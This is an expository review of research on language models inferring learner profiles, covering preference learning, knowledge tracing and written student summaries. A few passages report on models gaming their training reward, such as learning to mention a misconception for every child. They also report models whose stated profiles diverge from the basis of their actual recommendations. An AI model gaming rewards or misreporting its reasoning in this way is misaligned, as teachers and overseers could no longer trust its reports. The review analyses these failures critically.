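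An accurate prediction about a child can come from knowledge of children in general. In the flight study, Qiu and colleagues found that models did well at predicting real people's choices before seeing any of them, since most people want cheap flights. Google's small Gemma 2 model correctly predicted about 60% of simulated users' choices when the researchers gave those users preferences that real people had stated, but only 37% when preferences were spread evenly over all possibilities. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes the models as falling back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

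Gemma was less accurate the further a user's preferences were from the model's starting assumptions. Similarly, a profiler that assumes twelve-year-olds like short, concrete texts would be right about most of them, but its errors would mostly affect unusual children, who would benefit most from a personal profile.

A system can also learn about the population from its earlier students. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) tested this in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, using students simulated by gpt-6-luna, a current OpenAI model. Each student asked 24 questions and, for each one, chose between two answers in different teaching styles, such as a rigorous proof and a worked example. The system had to show answers close to the student's favourite. A version that learned about each student from scratch removed 27% to 30% of the avoidable loss from showing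 random styles, while one that also learned from previous students' choices removed 44% to 48%.

The design of the population model mattered. Two methods that learned an average student and shifted their estimate of every new student towards that average removed only 23% in one of the tests, less than learning from scratch. In a separate numerical simulation where users had nothing in common, relying on earlier users increased the loss by 13%. Puech and colleagues therefore added a check that uses the population model only while it predicts completed users' choices better than learning from scratch does. Because the students were simulated, the percentages are weak evidence about real classrooms, but a school could apply the same check to real data.

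### Losing early evidence

Besides having little evidence, a model may fail to use it. Ross and Andreas (2024), in *Toward In-Context Teaching*, had an early version of GPT-4 teach simulated students a mystery function called "wug". For some numbers x the function returned a × x + b, and for others it was undefined. One type of student started with a false belief about which numbers were undefined, the other with a false belief about the value of b. GPT-4 chose the examples and saw the student's answer to each before the correct one appeared. The researchers then asked it which of the two false beliefs the student had started with.

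Guessing between two types would be right half the time. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 64.2% after 10 steps to 60.4% after 20, 56.3% after 30 and 53.5% after 40. An ideal reasoner would not get worse on average with more steps, because it could ignore the extra ones.

Ross and Andreas attribute the decline to recency bias, with the model giving too much weight to the latest answers. Late in the conversation, the simulated students had learned the function and answered correctly whatever their type, so the mistakes that revealed their type were far back. This explanation fits the results of another of their tasks, in which students learning English past tenses were still making errors at the end of the session and GPT-4 identified their type every time.

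Whether recent answers should count more depends on what the profile is for. A tutor choosing the next exercise needs to know what the child can do now, so old mistakes may no longer matter. But a note about the kind of mistake a child tends to make on a new topic depends on the early answers, which GPT-4 failed to use.

The researchers also tried the task with adults, using a misleading hint to create the false belief. GPT-4 identified the type correctly 52.6% of the time, compared with 71.3% for ATOM, a Bayesian program the researchers wrote for the task. ATOM had the advantage of a built-in mathematical model of how each type of student learns. Its score shows that the answers contained usable evidence, so a lack of data doesn't explain GPT-4's result.

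### Learning a preference over several rounds

The flight study by Qiu and colleagues is closer to the Connecticut design, because the model had to infer preferences from choices. A simulated user had fixed preferences about four features of a flight. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and was then told which one the user wanted. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights.

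They compared the models with a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. It starts with 624 possible sets of preferences, all equally likely, and after every choice it rules out those that would have led to a different choice. Its accuracy is the highest that any system could achieve on average with these simulated users.

| Correct recommendations | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
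| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants, on 48 of the 624 users | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Random recommendations would score 33%. Llama 3, the best of the eight language models, needed five rounds to match the Bayesian program's accuracy after one. Gemma 2 did no better after 30 rounds than after five, and asking it to reason step by step didn't help. For models like this, collecting more choices from each child would produce none of the gains in the earlier table.

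Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models further, in two ways. The first used examples in which an assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. The second used the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its mistakes. Gemma 2's accuracy after five rounds rose from 37% to 61% with training on the correct answers, and to 76% with training on the Bayesian program's recommendations. The other two models showed the same pattern.

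Training on the Bayesian program's guesses works better than training on the correct answers, even though some of the guesses are wrong. In the first rounds, nobody could deduce the correct flight from the evidence, so an example that shows it teaches the model little about reasoning from evidence. The program's guess is what the evidence supports at that point. Random mistakes did not have this benefit. When the researchers replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones, Gemma 2 reached only 45%.

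The improvement carried over to tasks outside the training data. After Gemma 2 was trained only on flights, its accuracy rose from 37% to 66% for hotels and from 54% to 73% for shopping with real product descriptions. The researchers didn't test educational material or children.

With the 500 real adults, the Bayesian program and the models trained on its guesses did worse than with the consistent simulated users, but the models outperformed the program. This is partly because the program treats each choice as certain proof, so one careless click can permanently rule out the person's true preferences. A profiler for children needs a rule that allows for mistaken clicks, as in the 70% example.

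The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the training would help larger models or those that reason at length before answering. Researchers would need to test current models on this task before applying the scores of models without this training to products in use today.

### Whether the stated profile guides the model

Qiu and colleagues also asked the models to state the user's preferences, such as how much the user cared about price on a scale from 1 to 5. A simple program then worked out which flight those stated preferences implied. For the untrained models, that flight matched the model's own recommendation from 21% of the time for the small Qwen 2.5 model to 53% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

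A tutor could therefore show a parent a reasonable profile while basing its lessons on something else. For most of the untrained models, the flight implied by the stated preferences was correct more often than the direct recommendation (48% versus 37% for Gemma 2). This supports writing the profile down and having a separate component act on it, as the Connecticut system did.

However, a correct profile doesn't help if the model can't apply it. When the researchers gave Gemma 2 the Bayesian program's estimate of the user's preferences, its direct recommendations barely improved, from 37% to 38%. Training the models on the Bayesian program's guesses raised agreement between their stated preferences and recommendations to 81% for both Gemma 2 and Llama 3, but only to 35% for Qwen 2.5.

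### Whether the same session gives the same profile

A model can give nearly the same personality scores each time and still be wrong. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews with 555 American adults about recent emotional and social experiences. The participants also filled in a ten-question personality questionnaire in the same session. When a small OpenAI model scored the interviews three times, agreement between runs ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 across the five personality traits. But the inferred traits hardly matched the questionnaire results, and the highest correlation for any trait with any of the three models tested was 0.25.

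The questionnaire has only two questions per trait, so its scores are a noisy reference. Even if its reliability were as low as 0.5, correcting for that would raise a correlation of 0.25 only to about 0.35. With only the first 100 tokens (words or parts of words) of the interview, most correlations were below 0.06. With 1,000 tokens the best reached 0.22, but using the full interview brought no further gain.

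Profiles also depend on how a developer words the prompt. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) tested 50 open models from six families and found that no family was consistently the least sensitive to prompt wording. In essay marking, *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that short keyword prompts generally worked better than long guidelines when models scored separate traits, while longer descriptions often helped with a single overall mark. A learner profile is more like a set of trait scores, so a prompt that works well for overall marks may work poorly for profiling.

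In a study cited by Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, models sorted text into categories, and the share of correct labels ranged from 10% to 87% depending on the prompt and the category.

A profile of stable preferences should not depend on the order in which a child makes choices. A child who picks three vivid paragraphs and one plain one should get the same profile whichever came first. According to *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, language models meet this requirement only partially, because their predictions change with the order of the examples in a prompt.

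Training can remove much of the problem, at least in a narrow task. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested the flight models from the earlier study. Shuffling the first four rounds had no significant effect on the trained models, and neither did replacing one of the user's five choices with a random one, though three random choices did reduce accuracy. The model trained on the Bayesian program's guesses gave the same recommendation as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. The untrained model was close to chance.

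Replacing the model can also change the result, as it did in the Connecticut team's simulation. The more recent tutoring study by Puech and colleagues compared two current models on using a profile rather than writing one. Both models predicted, from the same description of a student, which of two answers that student would prefer. They agreed on 81% of 204 comparisons, so switching models would have changed about one decision in five.

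Two of the researchers also made these judgments and agreed with each other on only 70% of them. Part of the disagreement must come from the descriptions, since a paragraph about a student isn't enough to determine which explanation of a particular problem the student would like. A school that changes its model would need to test old profiles again, even if their wording stays the same.

### Whether confidence tracks correctness

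An unreliable profile would do less harm if it accurately showed how uncertain its inferences were. Pxplore, for example, attached a confidence of 0.80 to its inference that a student wanted more control. Such a score is useful if about 80% of the inferences that receive it are correct, a property called calibration. Testing calibration requires checking the inferences against independent information about many students.

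In the flight task, where the correct level of confidence can be calculated, Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the models put more probability on their first choice than the evidence justified. Training on the Bayesian program's guesses helped the models recognize hard cases. The correlation between the models' uncertainty and the program's was 0.61, compared with 0.30 after training on correct answers.

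Ahtisham and colleagues tested whether the explanation a model gives for a label can reveal that the label is wrong. They used transcripts of mathematics lessons in which trained educators had marked six kinds of teacher remark, such as pressing a student for reasoning or repeating what a student said. GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet labelled the same remarks and briefly explained each label. The researchers then trained a simple program to predict, from the words of the explanation alone, whether the label was right.

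The program's verdict was correct for 81% of the labels. Its published precision and recall imply that nearly half of the labels in the test were wrong, so always giving the more common verdict would have been correct about 54% of the time. Explanations of wrong labels were usually longer and contained more hedging words such as "might" and "could". Explanations of correct labels more often used words such as "because" to connect the label to something the teacher had said.

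The 81% figure may be somewhat too high. The researchers split the labels at random into training and test sets, so one model's explanation of a remark could be in the training set while another model's explanation of the same remark was in the test set. The warning signs also varied by model. Errors by GPT-5 and o3 were the easiest to detect, and errors by Claude 4.5 Sonnet were the hardest.

For learner profiles, the differences between categories matter more. When trained on a single category, a program detected remarks that ask for accuracy, which often contain telltale words, with an F1 score of 0.86 (F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1). The score was only 0.48 for remarks that press for reasoning, because recognizing them requires a judgment about the teacher's purpose. A statement such as "gives up easily" also requires a judgment about what lies behind the words,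 so errors in it would probably be hard to detect too.

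## Estimating what a student knows from answer records

A student's knowledge is the easiest part of a profile to check, because the student keeps answering questions. Learning platforms hold millions of these answers, so researchers can have a program predict the later part of each student's record from the earlier part and count the mistakes. Statistical programs have made such predictions since the 1990s, and a language model that replaces them should be at least as accurate.

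### Bayesian and deep knowledge tracing

Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced Bayesian knowledge tracing in 1994. It assumes that a student either has a skill or lacks it, and updates the probability that the student has it after each answer. The model uses four probabilities for each skill: that the student has it at the start, that the student learns it during an attempt, that a student who has it answers wrongly (a slip), and that a student who lacks it answers correctly (a guess).

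Suppose the estimate for a student stands at 0.4, with a slip chance of 0.1, a guess chance of 0.2 and a learning chance of 0.1. The student answers correctly. Students with the skill do so 90% of the time and students without it 20% of the time, so Bayes' rule gives

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75

The student may also have learned the skill during the attempt. That adds a tenth of the remaining 0.25, and the new estimate is 0.775. After a wrong answer the calculation is

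(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.04 / 0.52 ≈ 0.08

and the allowance for learning brings the estimate up to about 0.17. The same numbers predict the next answer. The student has a 74% chance of getting it right after the correct answer and a 32% chance after the wrong one.

The estimate depends on the order of the answers. It is 0.53 after a wrong answer followed by a right one, but 0.37 after the reverse order, because a student who fails first and then succeeds may have learned something in between. A teacher who doubts an estimate can redo the arithmetic and see which answers produced it.

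Deep knowledge tracing, which Chris Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces the four numbers with a neural network. The network learns from many students' records how each answer changes the chance of success on every skill. It usually predicts better, but nobody can redo its calculations by hand.

### Language models against knowledge tracers

*Towards Modeling Learner Performance with Large Language Models* (Neshaei, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison, using models that are now old. After further training on student records (fine-tuning), BERT, GPT-2 and a GPT-3 model roughly matched Bayesian knowledge tracing but not deep knowledge tracing. GPT-3.5, which was not fine-tuned, failed at the task. It had little information to work with, since each prompt contained only a question number and the student's totals of right and wrong answers.

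Hooshyar and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a small language model from 2024, each student's whole sequence of earlier answers, with the name of the skill for each answer. The data consisted of about 450,000 answers by 7,981 students on ASSISTments, an American platform for school mathematics. For 724 students who were not in the training data, each program predicted every next answer from the ones before it.

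| | Deep knowledge tracing | Llama 3, fine-tuned | Llama 3, prompted only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 72% | 64% |
| Share of wrong answers it predicted | 64% | 64% | 20% |
| Updates in the wrong direction | 41% | 45% | 50% |
| Average size of an update | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Training time | 51 seconds | 198 hours | none |

Always predicting a correct answer would have been right 59% of the time for these students. The prompted model was more accurate than that but failed to predict four out of five wrong answers, so a tutor relying on it would rarely anticipate a student's mistakes. Fine-tuning fixed this fault but took more than a week on two high-end graphics processors, whereas deep knowledge tracing trained in under a minute on one modest processor.

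An update counts as going in the wrong direction if the estimate for a skill falls after a correct answer or rises after a wrong one. The prompted model's updates did this 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. The rate for deep knowledge tracing was 41%, but such updates are not always mistakes. With the numbers in the example above, Bayesian knowledge tracing raises its estimate from 0.02 to 0.10 after a wrong answer, because it allows for learning during the attempt. The fine-tuned model's large swings are harder to justify. When one student correctly answered three questions in a row on multiplying and dividing integers, the model cut its estimate to 50% partway through, then raised it again to 85%.

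Hooshyar and colleagues stress errors early in a sequence, when a bad estimate can misdirect a student before there is much evidence to correct it. Among students whose answers rarely switched between right and wrong, the fine-tuned language model mispredicted 36% of early answers, compared with 30% for deep knowledge tracing. The gap was wider by the end of the sequence, at 25% against 12%, because the language model improved less as the record grew.

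Eedi, an online mathematics platform, ran a similar comparison on its own data. In *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026) trained three knowledge tracers on records from 12,800 students and tested them on 1,600 others. Each program started with a student's first ten answers and predicted the next forty as the record grew. One tracer, SAKT, uses the attention mechanism found in language models. Another, Eedi's own SemKT, also uses the wording of the questions.

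| | Accuracy | F1 | Time per student | Cost per year for 100,000 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemKT | 72.8% | 0.67 | 0.2 seconds | $1.73 |
| SAKT | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.1 seconds | $0.75 |
| Deep knowledge tracing | 71.8% | 0.65 | 0.1 seconds | $0.68 |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned | 71.0% | 0.59 | 27 minutes | $11,991 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.5% | 0.53 | 2 minutes | $1,230 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.6% | 0.53 | 55 minutes | $24,741 |
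| GPT-4o mini | 58.6% | 0.58 | 3 seconds | $2,322 |
| Llama 1B, prompted only | 33.5% | 0.25 | 27 minutes | $11,991 |
| Majority-class baseline | 66.5% | 0.40 | – | – |

No prompted language model beat the baseline on accuracy. The models compared better on F1, which here gives right and wrong answers equal weight. GPT-4o mini scored well above the baseline on F1, so its predictions carried information about the students. Llama 1B without training often failed to use the required answer format, and Eedi counted those replies as errors.

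The tracers are faster and cheaper, but accuracy is the stronger argument for them. Eedi ran the open models one prediction at a time on a four-core machine without a graphics processor, which is about the slowest way to run them. The cost of $2,322 a year for 100,000 students is 2.3 cents per student, and few schools would reject a better profile at that price.

The fine-tuned Llama came within two percentage points of the best tracer, although it is tiny by current standards. The good predictors differed from the poor ones mostly in having learned from other students' answers. The pattern is similar in programming, where *Teaching Language Models How to Code Like Learners* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained on students' Python submissions predicted the next attempt better than prompted models did.

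### Full question text and larger models

Language models might do better if they could read the questions. Most public datasets identify a problem only by a number and record only whether the answer was right, which leaves a model little to interpret. *Foundational ASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) provides 1.7 million ASSISTments answers from 5,000 students, with the full text of each problem and what the student wrote. The data therefore include specific wrong answers, such as a student answering 27 instead of 12 when asked how many batches of spice mix 9 cups of chili powder will make at ¾ cup per batch.

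Four open models, all much larger than those in the previous two studies, each made about 27,000 predictions for 500 students. The best, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, was right 56.2% of the time, and the others were right between 52.3% and 55.8% of the time. Always predicting "correct" would have been right 51.3% of the time. Giving the models 400 earlier answers instead of 50 made almost no difference.

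The sampling explains part of this poor result. From each block of ten problems, Worden and colleagues took the first one the student got right and the first one they got wrong. Strong and weak students therefore contributed similar numbers of right and wrong answers, so knowing that a student usually does well helped little. The models had to predict which particular problems a student would fail, which is harder than the task in the other studies. Worden and colleagues reported no knowledge tracer's score on the same sample, so 56.2% cannot be compared with Eedi's 72.8%.

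The models also overestimated how often students would answer correctly. Llama 3.3 70B correctly predicted 85.4% of the right answers but only 12.6% of the wrong ones. Worden and colleagues suspect that this comes from training on textbooks and worked solutions, in which almost every answer is right. When a student's answer was wrong, the models predicted that exact answer in only 4% to 14% of cases.

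In another test, relevant to any profiler that also chooses the next question, four models compared pairs of problems and had to say which one better separates strong students from weak ones. All four did worse than chance, scoring between 31% and 47%, perhaps because they always treated the harder problem as the better choice, even though a problem that nearly everyone fails does little to separate students.

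The strongest model in these comparisons is GPT-5, from August 2025. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025) compared it with 14 statistical models on single practice sessions. For 623 Eedi students, GPT-5 predicted 71% of answers correctly without training on student data, and the best statistical model predicted 72%. For 996 students from a Chinese platform, the figures were 81% and 87%, but those students got 85% of their answers right, so GPT-5 did worse than simply predicting that every answer would be correct. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and OpenAI has since released a new generation of models, so these scores probably understate what a current model could do.

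Results for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, help to explain why accuracy can be so low. On the Chinese data, read in English translation, its accuracy was 33% but its AUC was 0.78. It ranked answers well by how likely they were to be right, but predicted failure far too often because it did not account for how often these students succeed. On the Eedi data its AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the best of the 14 statistical models. A school could correct this kind of bias towards predicting failure by moving the cut-off between "right" and "wrong" until the predictions match the results of only a few dozen students.

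However, a cut-off can't replace what a knowledge tracer learns from thousands of students, for example that a particular problem is hard even for those who did well on the previous five. Worden and colleagues point out that a prompted language model is given only one student's record. Adding other students' records to the prompt would help in principle, but they quickly fill the space available.

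### When few students have been seen

A school that starts using a new platform has no thousands of earlier students, and in that situation language models have an advantage. Jung, Yoon and colleagues, in *CLST*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, on the records of 8 to 64 students. They described each exercise by the name of its skill, such as "division", and had the model answer yes or no to whether the student would solve the next one. The tests covered three mathematics datasets, one in science and one in social studies. These are the AUC scores on ASSISTments data from 2009:

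| Students in training | Deep knowledge tracing | Bayesian knowledge tracing, one skill for everything | CLST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.675 |
| 8 | 0.553 | 0.640 | 0.689 |
| 16 | 0.583 | 0.659 | 0.682 |
| 32 | 0.609 | 0.644 | 0.684 |
| 64 | 0.654 | 0.660 | 0.711 |

In four of the five datasets, all except a set of algebra records, Mistral without any training on students scored higher than deep knowledge tracing trained on 64 of them. Mistral has already learned that division and fractions are related, while a neural network that starts from numbered skills has to learn this from the student data. When Jung and colleagues replaced the skill names with numbers, the AUC on the algebra records fell from 0.722 to 0.659. The change made much less difference on the other datasets, and with 64 students in social studies, results were slightly better with numbers.

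The middle column of the table shows the results of a very simple method, which treats all exercises as a single skill and so tracks only how well the student is doing overall. With 8 students in training, it tied with CLST on one dataset and came within 0.05 on the ASSISTments data. Every method scored low in science and social studies. CLST did best, but with 64 students it reached only 0.60 in both subjects, not far above guessing.

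Fine-tuning on data from 64 students also brought the model's predicted chance of success much closer to the share of students who succeeded. Before fine-tuning, the two often differed widely. This matters for tutoring software that advances a student once the estimate passes a fixed level.

### Free text, dialogue and hybrids

Language models can also use students' written explanations. When a student adding fractions writes "I added the tops and then the bottoms", ordinary knowledge tracing records only another wrong answer. A language model can identify the misconception from that sentence, so the system needs to ask several fewer diagnostic questions. Much of what students type to a chatbot is of this kind and never becomes an answer that can be marked right or wrong.

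One way to combine the strengths of both is to have the language model interpret the conversation and the statistical model estimate what the student knows. Hooshyar and colleagues describe a system by Alexander Scarlatos and others in which a language model labels each turn of a tutoring conversation with the skill involved and whether the student got it right. A knowledge tracer then updates its estimates from those labels. According to Bhattacharyya and colleagues, such hybrids estimated students' knowledge in dialogue better than knowledge tracing alone. The labelling is the weak point, because if the language model mistakes a polite "ok, I see" for understanding, the tracer will record progress that did not happen.

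Eedi's SemKT is a different kind of hybrid. A small language model converts the text of each question, and of the misconceptions behind its wrong options, into numbers once, and the tracer reuses those numbers. Trained on data from 12,800 students, SemKT was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than SAKT, which identifies questions only by ID. Text seems to be most useful when data are scarce, as in the CLST experiments.

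A third arrangement, used in Khanmigo, puts the tracer's estimate in the language model's prompt and uses the language model only for teaching. In a company post cited in *Who Am I?* (Duan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Khan Academy reports that information about a student's recent performance and skill gaps improved the correctness of students' next answers by 6.1%.

Like Gemma 2 in the flight study, the language model may fail to use the estimate it receives. In an experiment that Hooshyar and colleagues describe, Conrad Borchers and Tianze Shou took 75 situations from a real tutoring system and gave three models the problem, the student's steps, the available hints and the skills involved. When they removed one element at a time, the models' replies changed measurably only when the student's incorrect steps were missing. The models were GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3, so newer models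 may respond to more of this information. A developer can easily test a model by changing the mastery estimate in the prompt and seeing whether the lesson changes.

### Profiles that have to predict

Knowledge tracers produce numbers, and a mastery of 0.53 in subtraction doesn't tell a teacher what is going wrong. A written profile can, but a fluent description may also be false. Berthon and van der Schaar's language bottleneck model makes the written profile pass the same test as a knowledge tracer. One language model, the encoder, reads a student's answers and writes a short summary. A second, the decoder, must predict the student's other answers from that summary without seeing the record:

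summary = encoder(answers)

P(correct) = decoder(new question, summary)

Anything the encoder leaves out is lost to the decoder, and anything false is likely to cause wrong predictions.

The encoder can be trained without example summaries to copy. It writes several different summaries for each student, and the decoder uses each one to predict 20 answers that the encoder has not seen. The reward for a summary is the share of these predictions that are correct. Suppose a student's four summaries lead to 12, 14, 15 and 19 correct predictions. The average is 15, so training makes text like the fourth summary more likely and text like the first two less likely.

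Berthon and van der Schaar trained Gemma 3 12B in this way on 800 synthetic students. Each student was a program with a set of mastered skills, unmastered skills and fixed misconceptions in arithmetic, such as failing whenever a 6 appears. The encoder received 50 answers per student. For test students with three or more misconceptions, prediction accuracy rose from 74% to 82%, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. For students with no misconceptions, it rose from 92% to 99%.

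Writing the profile was harder than using it. GPT-4o predicted 98% of the answers correctly from a true description of each synthetic student, but 80% from summaries it had written itself. Using GPT-4o to write the summaries and a weak model to predict answers from them also worked better than the reverse. A developer who can afford only one strong model should therefore use it to write the profile.

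With real students, the stronger models were usually somewhat less accurate when they worked from a summary of a student's answers instead of the answers themselves. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 71% to 68% on the Eedi data and from 81% to 76% on the Chinese data. After the researchers trained a Gemma decoder to work with GPT-5's summaries, accuracy rose to 70% and 83%. On the Eedi data, this combination had a higher AUC (0.73) than any of the 14 statistical models, but a lower one than Gemma 3 27B reading the answers directly (0.76).

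The summary method loses some accuracy, but it gives a teacher a text to read and correct. In one test, the researchers removed all questions on one of four topics from the record, then added a sentence to the summary about the student's mastery of that topic, as a teacher might. Adding the sentence raised accuracy from 75% to 79%. A teacher could not correct the internal numbers of a deep knowledge tracer in this way.

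The approach assumes that the student's knowledge stays the same throughout the record, so the researchers used single sessions. A summary of a whole term would also need to describe how that knowledge changes, and the published experiments don't show whether a summary can do this.

### What the summaries miss

As predictions improved during training, the summaries became more specific and more accurate about which topics a student had mastered. However, the share of misconceptions they identified did not change significantly, and neither did the number of false ones they contained.

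A summary can predict a student's answers well and still misdescribe what the student knows, as one published example shows. A synthetic student had mastered addition, subtraction and multiplication but failed at division, at anything involving a 6, at carrying in addition and at negative numbers. The trained encoder's summary listed subtraction as a weakness, "especially with negative results", division as consistently wrong, and multiplying by 6 or 7 as difficult. The published excerpt omits the problem with carrying and wrongly includes 7. Subtraction is also wrongly listed, since the student fails at it only when negative numbers come up. A decoder can predict many of this student's answers from the summary, but a teacher who followed it would reteach subtraction unnecessarily.

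The reward could not prevent this because it depended only on predictions. Two explanations that lead to the same predictions on 20 questions earn the same reward. If many of the subtraction questions have negative results, "weak at subtraction" may do nearly as well as "fails with negative numbers". A few subtractions with positive results would be enough to separate these two explanations, but an ordinary practice record might not contain them.

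Berthon and van der Schaar also rewarded the encoder for mentioning misconceptions. The reward depended only on whether the word "misconception" appeared in the summary, and the share of summaries containing it rose from under 80% to over 95%. They present this as evidence that developers can steer the summaries. It also shows that a system could easily learn to report a misconception for every child, whether or not the child has one.

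The researchers could make these checks because they had programmed the simulated students and knew the truth about each one. A GPT-5 judge compared the summaries with that truth and rated GPT-5's own summaries highest, so its ratings may be biased. The researchers had no true description of the real students to compare with, only the students' later answers.

### A profile alongside the full record

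CIKT (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a system from East China Normal University, also trains one model, the Analyst, to write profiles and another, the Predictor, to predict from them, but the Predictor sees the student's full answer record as well as the profile. The Analyst, a smaller model than GPT-4o, first learned to imitate profiles that GPT-4o had written and people had checked for formatting errors and contradictions. It then received a reward of +1 when its profile led the Predictor to a correct prediction and −1 when the prediction was wrong. The researchers retrained the Predictor on the improved profiles and repeated the cycle.

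With Qwen 2.5 7B in both roles, CIKT beat all seven knowledge tracers in the comparison. Its accuracy was 77.7% on both ASSISTments data from 2009 and a large Eedi dataset, while the best tracer reached 74.9% on the first and 73.3% on the second. In the results from Hooshyar and Eedi, by contrast, fine-tuned language models did worse than knowledge tracers. One likely reason for the difference is that CIKT's records include the difficulty of each question, calculated from how many students in the training data got it right. This gives the language model information about other students that it would otherwise lack.

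The profile contributed only part of the gain. When Li and colleagues withheld it from the trained Predictor, accuracy on the 2009 data fell from 77.7% to 74.9%. This drop overstates the profile's contribution, because the Predictor had been trained with profiles. A language model fine-tuned without any profiles is a fairer comparison, and it scored 76.5%. By that measure, the profile added 1.2 percentage points on this dataset and 1.6 on Eedi's.

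The Predictor's accuracy is also weaker evidence about the profile, because the Predictor can go back to the raw answers. In a language bottleneck model, a false statement in the profile makes predictions worse because the decoder has no other information about the student. In CIKT, the Predictor can learn to ignore a false statement that the record contradicts, but a teacher who sees only the profile may believe it. Li and colleagues had two experts compare 100 pairs of profiles from before and after training. Both experts preferred the later version in 82 cases, which shows that the profiles became more informative to read but not that they became more accurate.

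### Profiles that predict what a student will say

Duan and colleagues extended the idea from answers to conversation. Their data, 66,705 answers and 1,775 chats from 670 students, came from a mathematics platform where students practise alone and can open a chat with a human tutor when stuck. From a student's last eight answers and last three chats, a language model writes a profile in five parts: mastery of each skill, how that mastery is changing, misconceptions, behaviour in dialogue and style of writing. A second model, the simulator, then plays the student in a new chat. The first model receives a higher reward when its profile makes the simulator more likely to produce the messages the real student sent.

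The purpose is to build realistic practice partners for tutors, but the experiment also tests how much a profile captures about a student. Both models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, Duan and colleagues prompted the much stronger GPT-5.4 to play the same students. The best version of the prompt included the students' earlier answers and chats.

| Share of simulated messages that matched the real one in: | Trained Llama with profiles | Trained Llama with raw history | GPT-5.4, best prompt for each measure |
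|---|---|---|---|
| Type of message, such as an answer or a question | 64% | 60% | 50% |
| Being right or wrong | 52% | 48% | 47% |
| The particular mistake, when the student was wrong | 15% | 11% | 11% |

Training on data from real students again mattered more than the strength of the model. Profiles also worked better than raw history, which suggests that a good summary removes distracting detail. The last row matters most for teaching, and even the best system there reproduced the student's actual mistake only about one time in seven.

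Knowledge and behaviour each turned out to carry information about the other. When the researchers removed the parts about dialogue behaviour and writing style, the simulator also became slightly worse at matching whether the student was right. A student who hedges and writes "am i correct" reveals something about what they know. But a profile that stores a child's spelling and texting habits to predict mathematics answers also contains personal information that a mastery score would not.

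The published example of a profile before and after training has the same weakness as the bottleneck summaries. The student had answered one of three questions on squares and cubes correctly. The original profile, written by a GPT model, listed no recurring misconception. The profile produced after training included one, that the student treats the properties of square numbers "as unstable" or guesses. Duan and colleagues count this as an improvement, and the new profile made the student's real messages somewhat more probable. But two wrong answers are weak evidence of a misconception, and the chats used for the reward are not a fair sample of the student's work, because students tend to open them when they are stuck. Training on such chats rewards profiles that describe students as more confused than they are.

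## Inferring learning style and motivation from conversation

Researchers can check an estimate of a student's knowledge against the student's next answer, but they have no such test for a claim that the student prefers theories to facts or doesn't give up easily. They instead compare the claim with a questionnaire, as the Clemson study did, or with the judgment of people who read the same conversation.

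### The Clemson dialogues

Zamanifard and colleagues recruited 270 undergraduates in exchange for extra course credit. Each student filled in the Index of Learning Styles, chose a topic such as cybersecurity, game development or psychology, and worked through an open-ended problem with a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini. The interface blocked copying and pasting. Students had to send at least ten messages that helped solve the problem, and the chatbot asked for clarification if they tried to submit an answer without discussing it.

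The researchers kept 153 dialogues, with about 11 student messages each. They dropped the other 117 because the student had written too little, strayed off the task, just asked for the answer or tried to manipulate the chatbot, or because of technical faults or incomplete questionnaires. This selection gave the models good material, but a school can't select its chats this way. The models would probably do worse in ordinary use, where plenty of students just want the answer.

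GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then read the saved dialogues and gave each student one label on each of three scales. They did this once without examples and once with 60 labelled examples from other students in the prompt.

In the first version of the prompt, the researchers asked for scores instead of labels, with one score for each side of a scale and the two adding up to 11, as in the questionnaire. In a pilot with 12 students, these scores were unstable and often contradicted the questionnaire, so the researchers abandoned them. The labels were more consistent, partly because a small change in score, such as from 9 to 7, doesn't change the label.

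### Results on the three scales

Each cell gives accuracy first and balanced accuracy second. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| Scale | Majority-class baseline | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with examples | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active-reflective | 52.3% | 58% / 59% | 56% / 55% | 53% / 51% | 54% / 52% |
| Sensing-intuitive | 74.5% | 70% / 56% | 73% / 49% | 73% / 53% | 73% / 52% |
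| Sequential-global | 64.1% | 67% / 58% | 57% / 46% | 64% / 52% | 61% / 53% |

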